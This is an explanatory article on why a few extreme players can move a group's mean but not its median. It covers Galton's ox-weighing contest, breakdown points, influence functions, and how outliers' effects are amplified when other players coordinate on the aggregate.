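# Why a few extreme players can move a group's mean but not its median

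## What does it mean for a group's outcome to follow the mean or the median?

Groups often have to combine many numbers into one. Each member of a committee proposes a figure for next year's budget, and the committee adopts a single figure. Visitors to a fair guess an animal's weight, and someone combines their guesses into one estimate. In some games, each player picks a number and earns more the closer it is to the group's figure. The *aggregate* is the single number a group computes from all its players' numbers, and the mean and the median are two common ways to compute it. The choice between them makes little difference when the numbers are similar, but it can matter a great deal when one or two players choose numbers far from the rest.

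The mean is the sum of the numbers divided by how many there are. The median is the middle number when they are sorted from lowest to highest. For example, if nine players have the numbers 18, 20, 21, 22, 24, 25, 26, 28 and 32, the sum is 216, so the mean is 24. The median is also 24, because four numbers are below it and four are above it.

An even-sized group has no single middle number. If the player at 32 leaves, the two middle numbers of the remaining eight are 22 and 24, and the usual convention is to take the point halfway between them, 23, as the median. The same convention applies to the rate projections of the committee that sets US interest rates, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections for the Fed Funds Rate, Median*. It was needed in June 2026, when 18 of the 19 members submitted projections, according to the FRED Blog's *FOMC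 Summary of Economic Projections, June 2026* (2026). *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) mentions other conventions: always taking the lower of the two middle numbers, choosing between them at random, or accepting any value from one to the other.

The median is one of the *order statistics*, the values at fixed positions in a sorted list, such as the lowest, the middle or the highest. Finding them requires only that the values can be ranked. A panel that grades exams A, B or C can find the median grade, but it can't calculate a mean until it decides how many points separate the grades. Dietrich and List make a similar point about earthquakes: if the choice between a linear and a logarithmic scale of severity is arbitrary, the average of several experts' estimates has no meaning apart from the scale.

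The *trimmed mean* is a compromise between the two rules. The group drops equally many of its highest and lowest numbers and takes the mean of the rest. Dropping one from each end of the nine numbers leaves seven, with a mean of 23.7. Dropping four from each end leaves only the median.

An *outlier* is a player whose number is far from most of the others, whether through a mistake, stubbornness, mischief or strategy. Suppose the ninth player writes 100, or even 1,000, instead of 32, while the other eight keep their numbers.

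| Ninth player's number | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 24 | 24 |
| 100 | 31.6 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 131.6 | 24 |

When the outlier's number is 100, the mean is higher than every other player's number. When it is 1,000, the mean is far from every player's number, including the outlier's. The median, which is the fifth number in order, stays at 24. One player in nine cannot move the median arbitrarily far, but enough players together can. The smallest share of players that can move a rule's result arbitrarily far is that rule's *breakdown point*.

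### Squared distances and plain distances

The two rules behave so differently because each keeps a different kind of error small. Pick any candidate figure and measure how far each player's number lies from it. The mean is the figure that makes the sum of the *squared* distances as small as possible. The median does the same for the sum of the plain distances. The MIT lecture notes *M-estimates and robust location estimates* (2003) contain proofs of both facts, and Dietrich and List put the two rules into one formula. For a candidate figure *m* and players' numbers *x₁* to *xₙ*, choose the *m* that minimises

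|x₁ − m|^q + |x₂ − m|^q + … + |xₙ − m|^q.

Setting *q* = 2 gives the mean, and *q* = 1 gives the median.

The exponent determines how hard each number pulls on *m*. When *m* moves slightly, a squared distance changes at a rate proportional to the distance itself (the derivative of *d*² is 2*d*), so a number 76 units away pulls 76 times as hard as a number one unit away. The pulls balance when the distances below *m* and the distances above it have equal totals. In the original example, the numbers below 24 are 6, 4, 3 and 2 away from it, and the numbers above are 1, 2, 4 and 8 away, so each side totals 15. Changing the 32 to 100 raises the upper total to 83, and *m* must rise to 31.6 to restore the balance.

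With plain distances, the same nudge lengthens the distance to every number below *m* and shortens the distance to every number above it, by exactly the size of the nudge. Whether the total distance rises or falls therefore depends only on how many players' numbers are on each side of *m*, not on how far away they are. For the original nine numbers, the distances from 24 add up to 30, and those from 23 or 25 add up to 31. When the ninth player writes 100 instead, the total at 24 more than triples to 98, but 24 is still the best figure because the total at 23 or 25 is 99.

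The median still depends on which side of the middle each number falls. If the player at 18 were the one to write 1,000, that player's number would move from below the middle to above it, and the median would rise one place, from 24 to 25.

### Galton, the cranks and the ox

The English statistician Francis Galton argued in letters to *Nature* in early 1907 that groups should use the median to make decisions. The first letter, "One Vote, One Value", appeared on 28 February. According to Pearson's (1924) biography, *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, it concerned juries that assess damages and councils or committees that have to fix a sum of money. Galton wanted every member of such a body to have equal authority. He objected to the average because it "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness", a line Pearson quotes in the chapter *Statistical Investigations*. Members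 with extreme views get this extra power whether they are honest or scheming.

Galton argued for the median because a majority would vote against any other figure. Suppose the nine players vote on a budget. A budget of 26 fails because six of them named less, and 22 fails because five named more. The median is 24, and only four players would vote for less and four for more.

In another letter, *Ballot Box*, printed on 28 March, Galton (1907) wrote that removing any one value moves the median by only half a place, but may change the mean a great deal in a small group. In the nine-player example, when the ninth value is 1,000, removing that player lowers the median from 24 to 23 and the mean from 131.6 to 23.

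Between the two letters, on 7 March, Galton (1907) published *Vox Populi*, an article about a contest to guess the weight of an ox. Visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth had paid sixpence each to guess what the ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing, with prizes for the best guesses. Galton borrowed the entry cards, set aside 13 that were defective or illegible, and sorted the remaining 787. The published median was 1,207 pounds, and the published weight was 1,198 pounds. Galton thought this result reflected better on democratic judgment than one might have expected.

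The physicist Oliver Lodge wrote to ask Galton for the mean, according to the Wellcome Collection's catalogue entry *Lodge, Sir Oliver Joseph*, and a reader named Hooker estimated it at 1,196 from the percentiles in the article. Galton replied in the letter of 28 March that the mean of the full set of guesses was 1,197. This was closer to the true value than the median he was recommending, but he did not comment on that in his reply.

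The gap was wider than the printed figures showed. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to the worksheets and found mistakes in those figures. The show's organiser had reported a weight of 10 hundredweight, 2 quarters and 21 pounds, or 1,197 pounds, and the middle card, the 394th of 787, read 1,208. Galton's handwritten draft gave the wrong weight, 1,198 pounds, but the right error, 11 pounds. Someone evidently noticed that the subtraction didn't work and corrected the wrong number.

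| | As printed in 1907 | As rechecked by Wallis |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the ox (lb) | 1,198 | 1,197 |
| Median guess (lb) | 1,207 | 1,208 |
| Mean guess (lb) | 1,197 | 1,197 |
| Error of the median (lb) | 9 | 11 |
| Error of the mean (lb) | 1 | 0 |

The mean was exactly right, and the median was about 1 per cent too high. A trimmed mean would not have been more accurate, since, as Wallis points out, more trimming only moves the figure from 1,197 towards 1,208. Galton had noticed that the low guesses strayed further from the middle than the high ones. This pulled the mean 11 pounds below the median, which in this crowd happened to be towards the truth. The exact match was still partly luck. Pearson later calculated a standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread) of about 62 pounds, and with that much spread the means of similar crowds of 787 would commonly differ by about two pounds.

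The Plymouth crowd also contained no outlier extreme enough to ruin the mean. Dietrich and List remark that a few guesses of zero or of a million pounds would have left the median as it was. A guess that switches sides does shift the median by one place, but near the middle of Galton's list 41 places cover only 11 pounds, so the change would be tiny. In contrast, a single card reading a million pounds, in place of an accurate one, would have raised the mean by about 1,269 pounds, to more than twice the weight of the ox. Galton thought the sixpenny fee had discouraged practical jokers, which would have made such a guess less likely.

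Later writers have disagreed about whether the mean or the median represents the crowd's judgment. James Surowiecki's *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2004) presents the mean of 1,197 as that judgment. The economists David Levy and Sandra Peart accused Surowiecki of replacing Galton's median with a mean that Galton had never calculated, then apologised when Surowiecki pointed to the letter of 28 March. The Overcoming Bias post *Author Misreads Expert Re Crowds?* reproduces the exchange. Levy and Peart maintained the narrower claim that Galton reported the mean but never defended it, and the record supports them. In his 1908 memoirs, Galton again recommended the median for juries and councils, arguing that averaging gives unwise judgments more weight than wise ones.

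An aggregate can be judged by how close it comes to a true value or by whether each voter has equal power over the result. At Plymouth, the mean came closer to the true value. An ox has a true weight, but a committee's grant may have no true size, in which case only the second standard applies. Galton expressly declined in the March letter to enter the general dispute over the merits of the median and the mean. The mean's accuracy at one cattle show does not refute the argument about juries, nor does that argument show that the median is the better estimator.

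### Numbers as data and numbers as choices

The visitors at Plymouth had no stake in the crowd's median or mean, because prizes went to individual guesses and Galton borrowed the cards only after the event. Their guesses would have been the same whichever formula he used. Members of a budget committee, by contrast, care about the aggregate and may know in advance how the group will compute it.

Statistical theory mostly deals with the first situation. Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019) observe in *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation* that the process that generates a sample is typically independent of the estimation and unaffected by its result. They warn against applying the theory's conclusions directly to groups of people with interests of their own. In their example, an office sets its air conditioning to the mean of the workers' requests, so someone who wants the room slightly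 cooler has a reason to ask for it much cooler. Similarly, if the ninth of the nine players wants 32, reporting 32 yields a mean of 24, while reporting 100 yields 31.6.

A player's *peak* is the outcome that the player likes best. Preferences are *single-peaked* when an outcome gets worse the further it is from the peak in either direction. For example, a player with a peak of 24 prefers 26 to 30, and 22 to 18. That player could prefer either 22 or 27, which lie on opposite sides of the peak, because single-peaked preferences need not be symmetrical.

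It also requires an account of how players respond to each other. Suppose that each of the nine earns more the closer their own number is to the mean of all nine. If the other eight numbers stay the same, the player at 18 does best by switching to 24.75, the mean of those eight, because the mean of all nine is then 24.75 too. A player's *best response* is the choice that earns them the most, given what the others choose. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing alone. The original nine numbers are not an equilibrium, since the player at 18 would gain by moving. Any nine identical numbers are an equilibrium, whether everybody writes 24 or 240.

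Players can depart from their honest opinions even when their interests don't conflict. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that a large jury deciding by majority will almost certainly reach the correct verdict if each juror is more likely than not to have identified it. His proof relies on jurors voting for the verdict they believe in. Louis and colleagues recall that David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks challenged this assumption in 1996, arguing that such sincere voting is rarely rational even when all jurors want the right result.

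The arithmetic of the 100 and the 1,000 also holds the other eight numbers fixed. That is correct for a pile of cards on Galton's desk. But in a committee or a game, the other eight players may change their numbers when they expect the 100, and the median player may be one of those who do.

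## How far can a few extreme players move each one?

When one of *n* players changes their number by *c* and the others keep theirs, the mean changes by *c*/*n*. The ninth player's switch from 32 to 100 therefore raised the mean by 68/9, or about 7.6. If players may write any number, *c* has no limit, so one player can move the mean to any value. In a bigger group, that player just has to make a bigger change. To raise the mean by 10, one player among nine has to add 90, and one among 900 has to add 9,000.

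Many groups use a bounded scale instead, such as a score from 0 to 100. No number can then change by more than *R*, the distance from the bottom of the scale to the top, so *k* players together can shift the mean by at most *kR*/*n*. On a scale from 0 to 100, one player in nine can shift it by at most 11.1 points. The limit is usually a little lower, because a player who starts partway along the scale can't move the full distance. In the nine-player example, the largest possible change is from 18 to 100, which raises the mean by 82/9, or 9.1.

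Privacy researchers use the same calculation. They add random noise to published statistics to hide each person's contribution, so they need to know how far one person could move the result. *Accuracy Gains from Privacy Amplification Through Sampling for Differential Privacy* (2021) gives the most one person can move the mean as the largest possible change in that person's value, divided by the number of people.

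Since *k*/*n* is the outlier share *s*, the limit *kR*/*n* equals *sR*, which doesn't depend on the size of the group. On a scale from 0 to 100, a tenth of the players can shift the mean by up to 10 points, whether the group has ten members or ten thousand. A large group protects the mean against one or two extreme players, but not if their number grows in proportion to the group.

### Along the sorted list

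The median of the nine numbers is 24, the fifth in order, with 22 just below it and 25 just above. If one player changes their number, the new median can't be lower than 22 or higher than 25. If two players change theirs, it can't be lower than 21 or higher than 26, the numbers two places away. The upper limit holds because seven of the original numbers are at or below 26. At most two of those have changed, so at least five are still at or below 26, and the median, which is the fifth-lowest number, can't be above it.

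The same count works for any odd-sized group. The median starts at position *p* = (*n* + 1)/2, and changing *k* numbers can move it no higher than the original number at position *p* + *k* and no lower than the one at *p* − *k*. If the list has no such position, there is no limit in that direction. With nine players, four changes can raise the median no higher than the ninth number, 32, but five can raise it without limit.

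The table shows how the mean and median change on a scale from 0 to 100 when the players with the lowest numbers switch to 100, one after another.

| Players who switch to 100 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 24 |
| 1 | 33.1 | 25 |
| 2 | 42.0 | 26 |
| 3 | 50.8 | 28 |
| 4 | 59.4 | 32 |
| 5 | 67.9 | 100 |

With four outliers, the mean is nearly twice the highest ordinary number, while the median is still one of the ordinary numbers. With five, the median does worse than the mean. It rises to 100 however low the four remaining ordinary numbers are, while those numbers hold the mean down to 67.9. By Galton's voting argument, 100 is now the right answer, since five of the nine players would vote for it over anything lower. Whether the median has failed depends on whether those five players are mistaken or are just the majority.

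It also matters who switches. In the table, each new outlier crosses from the lower half of the list to the upper half. If the four *highest* players switch to 100 instead, nobody crosses the middle. The median stays at 24, although the mean climbs to 56.1. But the next number above 24 is now 100, so if any of the other five players also switches to 100, the median goes straight there. *Applications of Differential Privacy in Social Network Analysis* (2020) contains a formula for this danger. After *k* changes, one further change can move the median by at most the largest of the differences

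x₍p+t₎ − x₍p+t−k−1₎, for t = 0, 1, …, k + 1,

where x₍i₎ is the *i*th lowest of the original numbers. If the ends of the scale stand in for positions that don't exist, the limits for the nine players are 2, 3, 4 and 8 points for the first four changes and 76 points for the fifth. A wide gap beside the middle of the original list can cause a similar jump with fewer changes.

### The breakdown point

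Frank Hampel introduced the breakdown point, the smallest share of inputs that can push an aggregate arbitrarily far, in a doctoral thesis in 1968. In a later account, Hampel (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, credits inspiration from an idea that J. L. Hodges had published in 1967, the "tolerance of extreme values". Hampel's definition applied to whole populations, and David Donoho and Peter Huber's 1983 chapter became the standard reference for finite groups. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, state the finite version as

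(1/n) × min{k : sup |T(y) − T(x)| = ∞}.

Here *T*(*x*) is the aggregate of the original list *x*, and the supremum (the least upper bound) is taken over every list *y* that differs from *x* in at most *k* places.

One extreme player can move the mean any distance, so its breakdown point is 1/*n*. *The Breakdown Point* (Davies and Gather, 2007) gives the median's as ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋/n, where the brackets mean rounding down. This is 5/9 for nine players, just over one half. For eight players it is exactly one half, because the median averages the two middle numbers and four outliers can control one of them. In an odd-sized group, every other order statistic breaks down with fewer outliers than the median does. For example, one player can send the highest number to infinity, and two can do the same to the second-highest.

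Some authors instead define the breakdown point as the largest share of inputs that can change while the result stays within bounds. *Robust statistics* (Loh, 2023) uses this convention, which gives a breakdown point of 0 for the mean and 4/9 for the median of nine numbers. Books may therefore give the mean's breakdown point as either 0 or 1/*n*, depending on the convention they use.

No reasonable-looking rule seems able to do much better than one half, and a short proof covers rules that follow a common shift, meaning that the result rises by 10 whenever every player adds 10. The mean, the median and the trimmed mean all do this. Suppose there are eight players, and changing any four numbers never moves such a rule's result by more than some distance *M*. Now let four of the players add the same enormous amount, far more than 2*M*, while the other four keep their numbers.

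The new list differs from the original in four numbers, so its result must be within *M* of the original result. It also differs in only four numbers from a list in which all eight players add the enormous amount, so its result must also be within *M* of the original result plus that amount. These two values are too far apart for the result to be within *M* of both. The lecture notes *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003) prove the general case in this way.

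The proof depends on the common-shift requirement. Without it, a rule can easily have a breakdown point of 1 and be useless. For example, if a committee sets the budget at 24 whatever its members write, no member can move the result, extreme or not. A rule with a breakdown point of 1 can also be sensible. Davies and Gather point out that a group can achieve one if it knows in advance the range in which the true value lies, because it can refuse any result outside that range. They conclude that comparing breakdown points is useful only among rules that meet a requirement like the common-shift one.

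Even then, Davies and Gather argue, the requirement does not fully explain the median's one half. Take the numbers 1.5, 1.8 and 1.3, together with the same three numbers raised by a very large amount. You cannot tell from the list which trio is genuine, so every rule that follows common shifts breaks down. Now raise 1.5 to 1.51 in the upper trio only. A designer could use that difference to build a rule that follows common shifts and still gives a result near the lower trio. The median still breaks down, so its one half must depend on some further property, which they leave unspecified. They call the concept's success "more fragile than is generally supposed".

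Hampel replied that the example overlooks a detail of the original definition, which also accounts for tiny changes to the inputs. He guessed that the specially built rule would have a breakdown point of only 0.005 under that definition.

Breakdown points can also depend on the particular numbers in the list. The median's does not, but the breakdown point of a common measure of spread, the median distance from the median, does. Davies and Gather give an example of eleven numbers, five of which equal 1.3. If one more player switches to 1.3, the measured spread falls to zero, which statisticians count as a breakdown. The breakdown point for that list is therefore 1/11, compared with 5/11 for a list of eleven different numbers.

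On a bounded scale, such as 0 to 100, no number of outliers can push the mean or the median arbitrarily far, so the breakdown point no longer separates a fragile rule from a sturdy one. In *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, Ke and Avella Medina (2026) instead ask how many inputs must change to move a result by a chosen amount. For the nine players on a scale from 0 to 100, the answers are as follows.

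| Shift of at least | Players needed to move the mean | Players needed to move the median |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1 | 1 |
| 5 points | 1 | 4 |
| 10 points | 2 | 5 |
| 20 points | 3 | 5 |
| 50 points | 6 | 5 |

The median is harder to move than the mean only in the middle rows of the table. One player can move either one by two points, and it takes fewer players to move the median by 50 points than to move the mean that far.

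### The pull of a single player

The breakdown point concerns disasters. To measure the effect of a single player in a large group, statisticians use the *influence function*. Start with a large population *F*, mix in a tiny share *t* of players who all have the number *x*, and divide the resulting shift in the aggregate by *t*. The influence of *x* is the limit of that ratio as *t* shrinks to zero:

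IF(x) = lim (t → 0) [T((1 − t)F + tδₓ) − T(F)] / t,

where δₓ stands for a population in which everyone has the number *x*. The University of British Columbia's *Estimates Viewed as Functionals*, a set of lecture notes, works this out for both rules in a normal (bell-shaped) population with its centre at 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The ordinary players contribute 0 to the mean and the newcomers contribute *tx*. Dividing by *t* leaves *x*, so the mean's influence function is a straight line that rises without bound. A player ten standard deviations from the mean has ten times the influence of a player one standard deviation from it.

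For the median, suppose *x* is above the centre. When *t* is small enough, the new median *m* is still below *x*, so everyone below *m* is an ordinary player. Half of the whole population must be below *m*, which gives

(1 − t) Φ(m) = 1/2,

where Φ(*m*) is the share of a standard normal population below *m*. The equation doesn't contain *x*, so it makes no difference how far out the newcomers are. Differentiating at *t* = 0 gives an influence of 1/(2φ(0)) = √(π/2), or about 1.25, where φ(0) is the height of the bell curve at its centre. For an *x* below the centre, the influence is −1.25. The graph is a step: flat on the left, flat on the right, with a jump at the centre.

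In a large group, adding one player moves the aggregate by roughly that player's influence divided by the new number of players. If a player 3 standard deviations above the centre joins 99 ordinary ones, the mean rises by 0.03 standard deviations and the median by about 0.0125. If the new player is instead 300 standard deviations above the centre, the mean rises by 3 standard deviations, while the median still rises by about 0.0125.

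By contrast, players less than 1.25 standard deviations from the centre, about 79 per cent of a normal population, have more influence on the median than on the mean. The median limits the influence of a few extreme players but increases that of most others, which is why it varies more than the mean across normal samples without outliers.

The influence function describes only very small disturbances, and *Universally Optimal Robustness-Efficiency Tradeoffs for a General Class of Minimum Divergence Estimators* (2026) gives this limitation as a reason to study breakdown as well. Hampel invented the breakdown point for the same reason. It indicates how far one can trust a straight-line estimate that multiplies the influence by the share of outliers.

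### When a fixed share of the players are outliers

Between one stray player and a majority there is a range of cases, and for the median the equation above covers all of them. Suppose a share *s* of a normal population is replaced by players with very high numbers, and the other players are still normally distributed. Half of everyone must be below the new median, and only ordinary players are there, so (1 − *s*)Φ(*m*) = 1/2. Solving for *m* gives

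m = Φ⁻¹(1 / (2(1 − s))),

the point below which a share 1/(2(1 − *s*)) of a normal population lies. With *s* = 0.25, that share is 1/1.5, or two thirds, and two thirds of a normal population lies below 0.43 standard deviations.

Extreme players can't move the median further than this by choosing different numbers. Raising one player's number never lowers the median, a property Croux and Haesbroeck note for a family of similar rules in *Maxbias Curves of Robust Location Estimators based on Subranges*. The extreme players therefore move the median most when they all choose numbers far out on the same side. If half chose very high numbers and half very low ones, their effects would cancel and the median would stay at the centre.

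The formula assumes that the outliers come from all parts of the population. The median shifts more if the players with the lowest numbers become the high outliers, as in the nine-player table. The ordinary players below the new median then make up a share Φ(*m*) − *s* of the population, which must equal 1/2, so *m* = Φ⁻¹(1/2 + *s*). The table shows the median's shift in both cases, along with the mean's shift when the outliers come from all parts of the population and have numbers ten standard deviations above the centre. All shifts are in standard deviations.

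| Outlier share *s* | Median, outliers from all parts | Median, outliers from the bottom | Mean, outliers from all parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 2.5 |
| 0.40 | 0.97 | 1.28 | 4.0 |
| 0.49 | 2.06 | 2.33 | 4.9 |

If the outliers moved to 100 standard deviations, the mean would shift ten times as far, while the median's shifts would stay the same. But the median moves faster as the share of outliers grows. Replacing 10 per cent of the players, taken from all parts of the population, with outliers moves the median by 0.14 standard deviations, and increasing the share from 40 to 49 per cent moves it by more than one standard deviation.

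Hampel's rule of thumb is that straight-line estimates are very accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable somewhat beyond half of it. The rule overstates their accuracy for the median's worst case. The straight-line estimate, 1.25 times the outlier share, gives 0.13 instead of 0.14 at 10 per cent, but 0.31 instead of 0.43 at 25 per cent, which is half the breakdown point.

A bigger group does not remove these shifts. Klooster and Nielsen (2025) simulated groups of 25, 100 and 400 players, 100,000 times each, in *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination*. They drew the ordinary players' numbers from a normal distribution centred at 0 and placed every outlier three standard deviations above the highest ordinary player. Some runs had one outlier, and in others a fifth of the group were outliers. The table gives the average error in standard deviations.

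| Players | Mean, one outlier | Median, one outlier | Mean, 20% outliers | Median, 20% outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.198 | 0.052 | 0.973 | 0.315 |
| 100 | 0.055 | 0.012 | 1.085 | 0.317 |
| 400 | 0.015 | 0.003 | 1.180 | 0.318 |

With a single outlier, the errors in the mean and the median both shrink as the group grows, and in a group of 400 neither is likely to matter. With a fifth of the group as outliers, the median's error settles close to 0.319 standard deviations, the value from the formula, and recruiting more people would not remove it. The mean's error keeps growing, but only because Klooster and Nielsen measured the outliers' position from the highest ordinary number, which tends to be higher in a larger group.

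The median has the smallest worst-case shift in large samples from a normal population among rules whose result changes by the same amount when every value does. Huber proved this in 1964, as Martin and Zamar (1993) recount in *Efficiency-Constrained Bias-Robust Estimation of Location*. According to Croux and Haesbroeck, the result extends to other symmetric populations with a single peak. Chen (1998) showed in *A note on bias robustness of the median* that the median can lose this property when the population is not symmetric.

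Outliers can move two rules with the same breakdown point by quite different amounts before either breaks down. Croux and Haesbroeck compare the mean of the middle half of the numbers with the point halfway between the two ends of that half. Both rules break down at 25 per cent. By their formulas, outliers making up 20 per cent of a normal population can shift the first by 0.37 standard deviations and the second by 0.52. The same share of outliers can shift the median by 0.32.

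Huber's result concerns the worst case, which outliers don't always produce. Klooster and Nielsen simulated a rule named after the statistician John Tukey. Once a number is beyond a set distance, the rule gives it no extra weight for being further out. The rule had almost no error when the outliers were three standard deviations above the highest ordinary player, but this version used the true spread of the ordinary numbers, which a real group would have to estimate. When the outliers were only one standard deviation above the highest ordinary player, in groups of 25, the Tukey rule's error was 0.394 and the median's was still 0.315. Outliers can therefore distort such a rule more by staying fairly close to the other players, while how far they go beyond the others makes no difference to the median.

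## What happens when the other players respond to the outliers?

An outlier can also move the aggregate indirectly if the other players adjust to it. A shopkeeper who expects rivals to charge more may charge more too, and a forecaster who is afraid of standing out may move a forecast closer to everyone else's. The size of this indirect effect depends on how closely the players follow the aggregate and whether it is a mean or a median.

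### When players follow the mean

Suppose each ordinary player has a preferred number *θ* but also wants to be near the group's mean, *A*. Shapiro, Shi and Zillante (2009), in *Robustness of Level-k Reasoning in Generalized Beauty Contest Games*, use a payoff of this kind, adapted from a model by the economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin. A player who chooses *x* loses

(1 − r)(x − θ)² + r(x − A)².

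In their version all the players are trying to match the same unknown *θ*, and *A* is the average of the other players, which in a large group is almost the same as the mean of everyone. The loss is smallest at

x = (1 − r)θ + rA,

so *r* is the player's *coordination weight*, the part of the best response that follows the aggregate. It runs from 0 (not at all) to 1 (entirely).

Now let a share *s* of the group be *stubborn players*, who choose *b* whatever the others do. If the ordinary players' preferred numbers have a mean of θ̄, the mean of the whole group must satisfy

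A = (1 − s)[(1 − r)θ̄ + rA] + sb.

Solving for *A* gives

A = θ̄ + [s / (1 − (1 − s)r)] × (b − θ̄).

The fraction in square brackets is how far the mean moves from θ̄ towards *b*. If nobody responds, *r* is 0 and the fraction is *s*.

| Coordination weight *r* | 1% stubborn | 5% stubborn | 20% stubborn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 9.5% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 34% | 71% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 84% | 96% |
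| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The extra movement builds up in rounds. With 5 per cent stubborn and *r* at 0.9, the stubborn players first move the mean by 5 per cent of the distance to *b*. The other 95 per cent each move by nine tenths of that amount, which adds 4.3 percentage points to the mean's movement. They then respond to this additional movement in the same way, which adds another 3.7 points, and so on until the total reaches 34 per cent.

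The fraction also equals *s*/(*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *r*)). In this form, the group's mean is a weighted average in which each stubborn player's number has weight 1 and each ordinary player's preferred number has weight 1 − *r*. At *r* = 0.9, one stubborn player has as much influence as ten ordinary ones, because ordinary players give nine tenths of the weight in their choice to the mean and only one tenth to their preferred number.

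When *r* is 1, the ordinary players care only about matching the mean. With even one stubborn player, the only equilibrium is for everybody to choose *b*, but reaching it can take many rounds. If 1 per cent of the group is stubborn and the others copy the previous round's mean, the gap between their choice and *b* shrinks by 1 per cent a round, so halving it takes 69 rounds.

### When players follow the median

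Replace the mean in the best response with the median, *m*. Subtracting *m* from both sides gives

x − m = (1 − r)(θ − m).

As long as *r* is below 1, the factor 1 − *r* is positive, so following the median moves players closer to it but never across it. Since only the count on each side matters, the median of the choices is the same as if the ordinary players had written down their preferred numbers.

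If the stubborn players are all above the median, the outcome is therefore the same as when nobody responds. It is the 1/(2(1 − *s*)) quantile of the ordinary players' preferred numbers, which does not depend on *r* or *b*. If 5 per cent of players are stubborn, 52.6 per cent of ordinary players prefer a number below the outcome.

Suppose the preferred numbers are normally distributed around 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and 5 per cent of the group always choose 100. The mean is 52.5 if nobody responds, 54.8 at *r* = 0.5 and 67.2 at *r* = 0.9. The median is 50.7 in all three cases. If the stubborn players choose 1,000 instead, the mean at *r* = 0.9 rises to 378 and the median is still 50.7.

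This protection depends on the ordinary players having some attachment to their own numbers. At *r* = 1 they only copy the median, so any number they all choose, including *b*, is an equilibrium as long as fewer than half of the group are stubborn. The stubborn players can't force the others to choose *b*, but if the others all expect *b*, nothing in the rule moves them away from it.

### A guessing game with one spoiler

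In a well-known guessing game, players choose numbers from 0 to 100 and try to hit a target that is some fraction of the group's mean. If 15 players all try to hit a target of half the mean, the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0, because any higher number they all chose would be twice the target.

Now let one player always choose 100. If the other 14 all choose *x*, they hit the target when

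x = (14x + 100)/30,

which gives *x* = 6.25. The group's mean is then 12.5, and half of it is 6.25. If the 14 had stayed at 0, the spoiler would have raised the target only to 3.33, so their own responses account for nearly half of the final figure. The amplification formula gives the same answer, with *s* = 1/15, *r* = 0.5 and a preferred number of 0.

If the target is half the median instead, the spoiler doesn't affect the outcome. The median is the eighth number in order, which is *x* when the other 14 players all choose *x*. They hit the target only if *x* = *x*/2, which is true only at 0, so they settle there. The table shows where the other players settle as the number of spoilers grows.

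| Players who always choose 100 | Target is half the mean | Target is half the median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 16.7 | 0 |
| 7 | 31.8 | 0 |
| 8 | 34.8 | 50 |

The eighth spoiler gives the spoilers a majority and raises the median to 100. These figures assume that players have worked out where everyone will end up. First-time players usually reason only one to three steps ahead, according to Shapiro and colleagues.

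### Complements and substitutes

Economists call players' choices *strategic complements* when a higher number from one player gives the others a reason to go higher, and *strategic substitutes* when it gives them a reason to go lower. Fehr and Tyran (2005), in *Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes*, use competing firms as an example. Prices tend to be complements, because a firm often gains by cutting its price when its rivals cut theirs. Quantities tend to be substitutes, because a firm typically gains by producing less when its rivals produce more.

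In the model above, a negative *r* makes the players' numbers substitutes rather than complements, and the formula for the mean still holds. The ordinary players now offset part of what the outliers do. With 5 per cent stubborn players and *r* = −0.9, the mean moves only 2.7 per cent of the way to *b*, compared with 5 per cent when nobody responds and 34 per cent when *r* is 0.9. The median's equilibrium is the same as before because 1 − *r* is still positive, so responses neither amplify nor dampen the outliers' effect on it.

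John Haltiwanger and Michael Waldman first studied this contrast in *Rational Expectations and the Limits of Rationality* (Haltiwanger and Waldman, 1985), which considers populations that mix "sophisticated" players, who predict well what others will do, with "naive" players, who don't. Under complements, sophisticated players gain by partly copying the mistakes they expect from naive players, and under substitutes they gain by adjusting in the opposite direction. Naive players therefore have a larger effect under complements than their share of the population would suggest. Haltiwanger and Waldman (1989) applied this result to whole economies in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Complements*.

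Naive players may eventually learn, in which case they delay the group's adjustment without permanently changing the result. Fehr and Tyran simulated groups of four firms after a change that lowered the equilibrium price. When all four firms expected the previous period's average price to continue, prices took 12 periods to reach the new equilibrium under both complements and substitutes. When one firm instead correctly predicted what the other three would do, prices took two periods under substitutes but still took 11 under complements, where going along with the others was profitable.

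### Experimental tests

In *Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction*, Fehr and Tyran (2007) tested the prediction with 76 students in Zurich, who played in fixed groups of four for 30 periods. In each period, students chose a price from 1 to 30, and their earnings depended on that price and the average price of the other three. Ten groups played a version with complements, where a player's best response rose with the others' average, and nine played a version with substitutes, where it fell equally steeply. Both versions had the same equilibrium, and a given mistake reduced earnings by the same amount in each.

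After 15 periods, Fehr and Tyran gave players new payoff tables that cut the average equilibrium price from 25 to 12.5. Everyone knew that everyone had received them. A group of perfect reasoners would have moved to the new price at once. In the first period after the change, the average price was 6.6 above the new equilibrium under complements and 1.17 below it under substitutes. Groups with complements stayed measurably away from equilibrium for eight periods, while groups with substitutes were never distinguishable from it.

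Fehr and Tyran planted no outliers in these groups and relied instead on some students staying close to the old price, either because they were used to it or because they confused high nominal earnings with high real ones. The students also reported what they expected the others to charge, and in both versions their own prices were close to the best responses to those expectations. The expectations themselves differed between versions. In the first period after the change, they averaged 8.0 above equilibrium under complements and 0.9 above under substitutes.

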